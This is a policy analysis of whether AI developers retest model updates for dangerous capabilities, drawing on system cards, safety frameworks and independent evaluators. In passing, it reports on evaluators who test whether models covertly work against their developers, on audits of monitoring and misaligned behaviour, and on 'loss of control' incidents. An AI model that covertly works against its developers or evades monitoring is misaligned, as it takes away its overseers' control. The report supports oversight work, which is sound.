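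- In biology and chemistry, it found that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty".
- In automated research, it found the model well below its human researchers and engineers. METR's external tests produced consistent findings.
- On misalignment, it adopted the "low" rating from the August Risk Report.

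Anthropic published the analysis required for a "significantly more capable" model, so an outsider does not have to decide whether this model was one. The company released the card 18 days after the Risk Report, but the card did more than repeat the report's findings on biology and research.

The baseline can move quickly, as it did when Mythos 5.1 joined it three weeks before Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and was at or slightly above it in AI research. Opus 5.5 was therefore probably not significantly more capable than every model already analyzed, but Anthropic tested it anyway. Sonnet 5.5 ranked just below Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' general index, so it was even less likely to need a separate analysis.

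The concern that a thin addendum could reset the baseline applies less to these cards, because both contain new findings on dangerous capabilities. A later model would at least be compared with one that Anthropic had tested. Misalignment is a partial exception, since the overall rating for Opus 5.5 refers back to a report with a coverage date ten weeks earlier.

Copies of these cards are also worth saving, because Anthropic may correct them after publication. On June 25, it changed the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Anyone who compared the original summary with the August report would have wrongly concluded that the rating had not changed.

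Model 2 is harder to assess because Anthropic used it only internally. The company described it as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, which suggests the model did not need an analysis before the August report. But thezvi points to a larger gain on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That result is more relevant than the overall comparison because automated research is one of the two risks that matter for internal models. However, the 30-day deadline began only if Anthropic determined that the risk was significantly higher, and the company has not disclosed such a determination.

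### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

By November 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again with a system card. This time the dispute was about the card's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons, but objected that nobody outside the company knew what result would have changed that conclusion.

The biology results show why this matters for a series of small updates. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. That is a 1.8x increase between two models released within about two months of each other. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new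 its ideas were. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable on this evidence, but it would be easier to check if the company had announced in advance what feasibility score would cross the threshold.

thezvi disagreed outright with Anthropic's finding on automated research. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The company's threshold involves a doubling of the pace of progress, so thezvi argued that Anthropic could not confidently claim to be below it.

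The two figures measure slightly different things. METR's estimate concerned a stronger internal model, and under version 3.4 a speedup counts only if overall progress in AI capabilities doubles. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the threshold is not met. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's estimate and still conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But an estimate of 1.9 with a range up to 3 gives little reason for confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold twice since February.

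## Updates from Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind published a model card for each main Gemini point release from December 2025 to September 2026, but for most of these releases it relied at least partly on dangerous-capability tests of an earlier model. In its best-known lapse, in March 2025, it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before publishing a model card. xAI published model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, and Meta published a safety report for Muse Spark. Those documents do not show whether either company retested its later versions.

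In the table, "not established" means that the question is open, not that a document is missing. Most of the Gemini card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists only the latest date for each card, so a card's first version could be older.

| Version | Release | Document | Dangerous-capability tests | Trigger or reason mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025; test results by May 9 | Run | Regular schedule and exceptional jumps |
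| Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) | May 2025 | May 9, 2025 | Some cyber tests rerun | Earlier version had reached a cyber warning level |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | December 17, 2025 | Carried over from Gemini 3 Pro | Less capable than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 19, 2026 | Rerun | Fixed schedule and significant jumps |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | May 19, 2026 | Cyber tested; rest carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase |
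| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | July 21, 2026 | Cyber tested; rest carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | August 13, 2026 | Rerun | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | Carried over from Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Last updated August 20, 2025 | Not established | Not established |
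| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Run | Not established |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.7 | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Safety report, date not established | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Spark updates up to 1.3 | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the model still had no model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, thought it was a bigger problem that nobody outside Google could tell without the card whether the company had done any safety evaluations.

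Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model. Google said in the six-page card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" on X, according to Fortune.

The results were in the model card by May 9. Google compares its models with capability thresholds it calls critical capability levels, and sets a lower alert threshold for each as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical capability level, but it reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google responded with a plan to test models more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

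By then Google had released a second preview, known as 05-06, and the May 9 edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers both versions. Google reran one set of cyber challenges on the new version, which solved 22 of 48, compared with 21 for the March version. Google reported no new results from a second cyber suite or from its tests of weapons knowledge, AI research and deceptive behavior.

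This selective retest followed from how Google sets its alert thresholds. If a model stays below the threshold in an area, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level in that area. The March version had stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyberattacks, so cybersecurity was the only area where Google could no longer assume this.

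The benchmark results support Google's choice to retest cyber capabilities and carry over its other results. The May version rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on a test of writing code, but fell slightly in science and mathematics. Readers can also compare the new cyber scores with the old ones. The main weakness is that Google did not disclose when the next regular round of testing was due, so outsiders could not tell how long it would rely on the older results.

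Some developers also complained that requests for the dated March preview had begun going to the May version. If so, customers who had chosen the March version received a silent update.

Google probably did not break its own framework. Version 2.0 was in force, and in it Google stated only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly. Google wrote in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. On that reasoning, it could have released Gemini 2.5 before testing it. The card does not date the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came before the release. The delay in publishing is much easier to establish.

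### What "experimental" and "preview" meant

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", holding that the full report was not due yet. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. A fuller report on Gemini 2.5 appeared in late June.

Previews can change quickly, which is a practical reason to delay a long report but not a short summary of the dangerous-capability results. The second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived about six weeks after the first, so a long report on the first would soon have been out of date. But anyone could already use the model, and calling it a preview did not change what they could do with it.

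Google also used its labels inconsistently. In April, it called the March version "Preview". In May, it renamed that version "Experimental" in the card and used "Preview" for its successor.

A model can also remain experimental permanently. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote. Google did test the model for dangerous capabilities, since it used the results for comparison in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

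In August 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They asked Google to:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
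- publish safety evaluations for every future release on a set timetable;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google had told Time magazine that it gave the institute access only after the March 25 release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

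The request for a timetable addressed the lack of a deadline in Google's promise at the 2024 summit to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Without a deadline, a company can argue that a late model card still counts. The proposed definition of deployment would have prevented Google from using the "experimental" label to postpone its report.

Google has since reported more promptly. Gemini 3 Pro also launched as a preview, and its model card is dated November 18, 2025, the day of the launch. Google DeepMind published a separate report on the model under its safety framework the same month.

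The current framework also makes it harder to exempt a release from assessment by labelling it a preview. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. A footnote allows an exception for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. A public preview like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be hard to justify under that exception.

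### Gemini point releases with new tests

Version 3.1 of the framework requires a new assessment of an updated model only if the model is materially more capable and Google believes the added capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. Google compares the model with the last version that had a full assessment, so gains from small updates add up, as they did under Anthropic's old 4x rule.

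Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework still applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives results in five areas. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google still placed the model's average below the alert threshold, but the card does not give the threshold.

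Google concentrated on Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation to reason. It also ran cyber tests with and without that mode and found no sign that Deep Think made the model better at hacking. OpenAI published no comparable results for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it released two weeks later.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by thezvi, criticized the model card as thin and said Google gave only a quick summary of its framework tests. That is fair for most areas, where the card has conclusions but few scores. Google referred readers to its November report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail, but that report could not contain results for 3.1 Pro.

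Gemini 3.7 Flash received the next full set of tests, even though Flash models are Google's cheaper line. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), it reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no critical level. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both weapons scenarios they tried. Google concluded the model was still below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards some details. Google also published a separate framework report.

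The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 93 days apart, and the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash are 175 days apart. Google wrote in February that it tests "at a fixed cadence", but it did not state the interval in the card. Google could have run rounds of testing without publishing them, so the uneven gaps don't show that it missed one.

### Gemini results carried over

Gemini 3 Flash is the simplest case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) explained that the company could rely on its results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. Gemini 3 Pro had come out a month earlier, so improvements in elicitation since then were unlikely to have changed the results.

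Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives a weaker explanation. Google relied on its February tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for everything except cybersecurity, where it did further testing. It said Gemini 3.5 Flash excelled at coding and work as an agent but showed no material increase in the areas Google's safety framework covers. In July it used nearly the same words for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

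Google's own benchmark results make the July statement hard to accept without further evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the company's most generally capable model, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash beat it on all eight benchmarks in the model card.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning engineering | 42.6% | 63.9% |
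| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 12% | 49% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 76.2% | 83.0% |

The gain on MLE-Bench matters most because AI research is one of the framework's risk areas. Google reported no new test in that area for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It might answer that engineering exercises measure something narrower than the ability to speed up AI research, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold. Google could also have argued that the improvement did not undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, which would satisfy the other half of its rule. Instead, it claimed no material increase, and the card contains no evidence for that claim outside cybersecurity.

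On April 17, version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks below the critical levels. Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two months earlier. The cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash mention only critical levels, so readers cannot tell whether Google checked either model against the tracked levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the first Flash model with published results for the tracked levels.

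Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for weapons in February, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was above it in August. Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash could have been the first to cross it without anyone outside Google knowing, but the tests or the threshold could also have changed in the meantime.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came out 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again reports no material increase and carries over the conclusions about dangerous capabilities. Google had a better basis for doing so than in July, because the baseline was recent and the same framework applied to both releases.

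Cybersecurity is the exception. Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached it too, but the card for its successor mentions no additional cyber tests. According to tbreak, Google claimed "substantial gains" for the new model and designed it for long coding tasks and autonomous agents. Google may have tested its cyber skills, since it refers to "our assessments" and its framework allows light automated checks of an update, but outsiders can't verify the conclusion without published scores.

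Google released a specialized version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, at the same time. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says this version has more permissive cyber safeguards and helped Google's researchers find a critical vulnerability in less than two hours, work that usually takes months. On November 23, 2026, Google's list had no separate card for the Cyber version, and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash did not mention it.

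In April 2025, when a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", Bankston worried that Google would stop releasing separate results for versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity, Fortune reported. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model. Google has documented its general-purpose updates better than he feared, but his concern closely fits the Cyber version. Results for the standard model would be enough only if the two versions had the same cyber abilities, and Google's announcement suggests that it offers the Cyber version because it is more useful for cybersecurity.

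The list also had no entries for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon, which could have been released after that date or could share a card with another model.

### Grok 4 to Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries only a "last updated" date of August 20, so it doesn't show when xAI first published it. A copy saved on the release date would be needed to establish whether the card was late. xAI wrote that because its models push the frontier, it was committed to reducing their risks through both evaluations and safeguards.

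The evidence of new testing is better for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities under the company's framework. It covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with methods and results for each. An outsider can therefore conclude that xAI did more than repeat its findings for Grok 4.

Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents together. Several agents may be more capable than one, so it matters which mode produced each score, as with OpenAI's Pro versions.

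It is unclear whether Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had cards at release, received them later or never had them. This matters because Grok 4.5 was a strong model. In Google's July comparison, it scored 64.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. If xAI published nothing new for Grok 4.5, the latest public evidence on it would be the results for Grok 4.20, and Grok 4.5 might be considerably more capable than that model.

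It is also harder to tell which rule applied at xAI than at Google. xAI cited its "Risk Management Framework" for Grok 4 and its "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" for Grok 4.20, and Zhu found five versions of its policy with no explanation of any revision. The introduction to the Grok 4.20 card, which was published in April 2026, gives only the year 2025 as the framework's date. An outsider would have to compare the texts to learn whether the condition for retesting had changed between the two models.

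### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 to succeed its Llama 4 models. Critics had faulted Llama 4's model card, like Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for being short and giving little detail. For Muse Spark, Meta published a longer document called a Safety & Preparedness Report.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes that report in a comparison of safety documents from four developers. It proposes a useful standard for all of them, which is that a reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. For an update, the argument has to start with measurements of the updated version or a reason why the old measurements still apply.

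The report on the original Muse Spark can meet that standard for the model's successors only if Meta gave such a reason. Public evidence does not show whether Meta gave one for any update up to version 1.3, or which version of its framework it applied to each.

In Google's August comparison, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point above Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google fully assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash and found that it had reached two alert thresholds. Models with similar general scores may differ in biology or hacking skill, but Muse Spark 1.2's score makes it hard to dismiss the model as too weak to be worth testing.

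Meta may have had no duty to reassess some of its updates if the version of its safety framework in force in 2026 still covered only models that exceed the frontier, as one text from early 2025 did.

### Developers without a trigger

Twelve developers published frameworks after the 2024 summit, including the five whose updates appear in these case studies, as well as Microsoft, Naver, Cohere and G42. A framework does not necessarily include a firm rule for updates. Naver, for example, dropped its numerical trigger.

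Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. The study found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A low score means that outsiders will often struggle to tell what a developer had to do, but not that the developer failed to test its updates, because the study measured what companies promised rather than what they did.

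The twelve do not include China's main developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Either company may test its models under an internal policy, or may have published a framework since. But if no public framework applied when a model changed, there is no published trigger for reassessment, so an outsider can ask only whether the company tested the update and whether any law required it to.

Comparing developers by the number of commitments they broke would be misleading, because a company that made no commitments, unlike Google, cannot break any. The count would favor companies with the weakest frameworks or none.

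## Reaching a finding and what independent reviewers could add

An outsider can reach one of five findings on whether a developer met its duty to reassess an update. Of the six main cases, only one is an established breach. In two others, the company holds the evidence that would settle the question. Independent reviewers could examine it, but the evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 have other tasks.

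### Five findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Reassessment shown | New dangerous-capability results that the developer ties to the updated version |
| Consistent with the record but not shown | A positive reason to think the developer met its duty, which outsiders can't fully check |
| Cannot be determined | None; a deciding fact is missing, such as which rule applied or whether the tests took place |
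| Apparent breach | Proof that a rule applied, and evidence that the developer did not follow it |
| Admitted breach | The developer's own acknowledgement that it missed a requirement |

The finding "consistent with the record" also covers updates that probably needed no reassessment. It requires a positive reason, not just a lack of contrary evidence. That reason can be a specific statement from the developer or published results for a stronger model.

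Sometimes a developer accepts the facts but disputes what the rule requires, as OpenAI did over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer hasn't admitted a breach, but the accepted facts can support a finding of an apparent breach if the critic's reading of the rule is clearly better.

Each finding should cover one duty, because a developer can test on time but publish late, and a single verdict on both would be wrong about one of them.

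### Where the burden of proof lies

The argument for presuming good faith is that a missing card is weak evidence of a broken promise, since a developer that kept all its promises may not have published one either. Suspicion can also put open developers at a disadvantage, because one that discloses its own lapses, as Anthropic did in 2024, looks worse than one that keeps quiet about them.

The argument for presuming nothing without a document is that the developer knows whether it ran the tests and can disclose this in a sentence, while an outsider may have no way to find out. The developer also has a commercial interest in the release. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that board members, senior managers and many employees can't easily see whether their own company follows its framework either. Even a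 sincere assurance from a spokesperson may therefore be weak evidence.

The fairest rule is that each side must prove its own claim. A developer that claims to have reassessed an update must supply evidence, and a critic who alleges a breach must show that the rule applied and that the developer did not follow it. If neither succeeds, the finding is "cannot be determined", which does not imply a breach.

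### Findings on the main cases

| Case | Finding | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Cannot be determined | The beta framework probably called for tests but let OpenAI keep the results private |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Consistent with the record but not shown | Tests were due only if the update had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and the stronger o3 had not reached High |
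| Anthropic's late evaluations, 2024 | Admitted breach | Anthropic disclosed that it finished three days after its deadline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consistent with the record but not shown | It met the time limit, but only Anthropic could measure the gain in effective compute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reassessment shown | Google published test results by May 9, 2025, though it did not date the tests |
| Grok 4 | Cannot be determined | The only date on xAI's card is later than the release |

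The burden of proof matters most for GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. A reviewer would call both consistent with the record if they presumed good faith, or apparent breaches if they treated silence as guilt. The other four findings are based on published facts and would probably stay the same either way.

None of the six is an apparent breach, partly because of how developers wrote their rules. A finding of apparent breach needs a firm requirement, but several of these rules left the decision to the developer or allowed it to keep the results private.

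### What inside access would settle

For GPT-4.1, a reviewer would mainly need the dates and contents of OpenAI's test runs before the release. For Opus 4.1, the deciding record is Anthropic's measurement of effective compute. Under the current discretionary triggers, a reviewer could check whether anyone at the company considered an update, when, and which baseline they used. At OpenAI, the reviewer would start with the Safety Advisory Group's records.

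Access would not settle what a rule means. For example, if a reviewer found that OpenAI had skipped the tests because it considered GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", someone would still have to decide whether the beta framework allowed that exemption.

Access would not prove that the tests were good, either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research warns that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

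A court can sometimes compel a company to produce records that an invited reviewer could only request. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The allegations it describes concern 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", not missed reassessments.

### Third-party compliance reviews

In a third-party compliance review, an outside organization checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. Whether the framework is good enough is a separate question, which Homewood and colleagues leave to "adequacy reviews".

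They describe four kinds of information that a reviewer could use:

- structural information, such as organization charts and public policies;
- procedural information, such as internal reports;
- operational information, such as interviews with staff about what they do in practice;
- technical information, such as code and monitoring systems.

The "minimalist" version uses only structural information, which would be almost useless for checking a reassessment trigger because an organization chart can't show whether anyone compared an update with its baseline. Internal reports could show that comparison, and technical records could confirm it.

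Homewood and colleagues also suggest turning a framework into a list of controls and checking each one. One control for updates could require a dated record of each release, naming the baseline model and the decision. A reviewer could then check a sample of these records. At Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2026, a reviewer doing this yearly would have about 14 flagship releases to choose from, as well as cheaper models and unnumbered changes.

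No type of firm has all the necessary skills. The paper rates evaluation organizations such as METR high on AI expertise but low on experience with compliance reviews, and the Big Four accounting firms the other way round. Its "more ambitious" version therefore pairs the two.

The most serious risk is that reviewers wrongly find a developer compliant. They may be lenient to keep a large client or sell it other services. Staff may also withhold information from reviewers, although Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

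Contact between a developer's staff and outside reviewers can be delicate. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could hinder a review, because reviewers need staff who are willing to explain why a record is missing.

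By May 2025, Anthropic had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and under version 3.4 of its policy it still commits to a procedural review about once a year. On that schedule, at least one review should have taken place by late 2026. But Anthropic does not promise to publish the result, name the reviewer or give the reviewer any particular records, so the lack of a published review would not show that Anthropic had skipped it.

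Anthropic's rules for full external reviews of its Risk Reports are much stricter than its rules for the yearly compliance review. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its findings and assess the redactions. But these reviews are mandatory only in limited circumstances, such as when the Trust requests one. Applying the same standards to the yearly compliance review would make it far more useful to outsiders.

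### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers, argued for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from the idea, but the incident supports its argument.

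On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. It is sending six people for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

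Checking whether an update met a reassessment trigger is not one of these tasks. The access might allow such a check, since OpenAI may share model checkpoints, evaluation data and technical documentation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which could include a claim that an update had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

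The terms limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which helps readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to check.

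Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's whole scope as "part of one model's training", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If Meinke is right, the access would be too narrow to judge an update, because that requires records of at least two versions.

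Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, but that evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions and what they publish.

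Independent evaluators depend on developers to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that, when writing and redacting the report, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders. A reviewer checking an update could face the same pressure, and would also have to notice when records were missing.

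### Scorecards and other outside assessments

Public scorecards cover more companies but rely mostly on what those companies publish or report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators across six domains. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes a question about outside testing of one specified model, and OpenAI answered by describing its work on o3. That answer does not cover GPT-4.1, which was released two days before o3, and readers have to take OpenAI's account on trust.

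Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' written safety frameworks, not whether the companies followed them. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could have checked compliance without any risk of leaks to outsiders.

METR has more access, but its work doesn't cover every update. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's risk assessments and has no entry between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in that period. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR saw non-public information but assessed whole companies, on a schedule unrelated to releases.

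An outside test also can't replace the developer's own. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those the company runs under its Preparedness Framework.

### The smallest useful disclosure

Outsiders would need much less inside access if developers published five facts with every update. The table shows what Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, could publish for an update released on June 9. Larch's framework requires reassessment after six months or a gain of 10 percentage points on its tests in any risk area.

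| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | larch-4.2-2026-06-09 |
| Baseline model | Larch 4 |
| Date of last full assessment | January 5, 2026 |
| Measured change since the baseline | Cybersecurity up from 31% to 38%; biology up from 52% to 53% |
| Decision | Reassessment not required; safety committee, June 4 |

Anyone can check that Larch 4.2 is within both limits and that the next update will require reassessment if it adds three more points in cybersecurity or comes out after July 5. The figures could be wrong, but Larch has made claims that a reviewer or a leak could disprove.

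These facts are most useful when a developer decides that no new tests are due, because that is when it tends to publish least. They would have shown which model OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with and whether it decided that the beta required tests. A developer with a discretionary trigger could publish the evidence behind its decision instead of a numerical limit. Updates that add tools or a higher effort setting without changing the weights also need an entry, which should list the new configuration beside the snapshot.

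### Objections and replies

Developers worry that outside reviewers could expose trade secrets. A person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. Working with third parties can also create security risks, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

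These are good reasons to vet reviewers and control what they can take away, but weak reasons not to disclose the five facts. Only the measured change is likely to be sensitive, because it could show rivals how fast a developer is improving. Larch could publish a range, such as "less than 8 points", and give the exact figure to a reviewer. Rivals can already run public benchmarks on the model, so they would learn little more from the range.

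The burden would be small for numbered releases, since a developer needs most of these facts anyway to decide whether its trigger applies. For frequent unnumbered changes, the developer could publish a monthly entry giving the total change since the baseline, as long as it still checked its trigger before each release. Cost is a stronger objection to full compliance reviews, which Homewood and colleagues accept may be too expensive for smaller companies.

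Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer could choose tests that barely register an improvement, or stop training just below its limit. Naming the tests in the framework in advance would make it harder to choose convenient ones, and readers would notice a series of updates just below the limit. Splitting a large update into several small ones would not help the developer, because the baseline would stay the same. But a developer could still get low scores by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Only someone who can examine how the developer ran the tests is likely to catch that, so the yearly compliance review should include a sample of these entries and the test records behind them.
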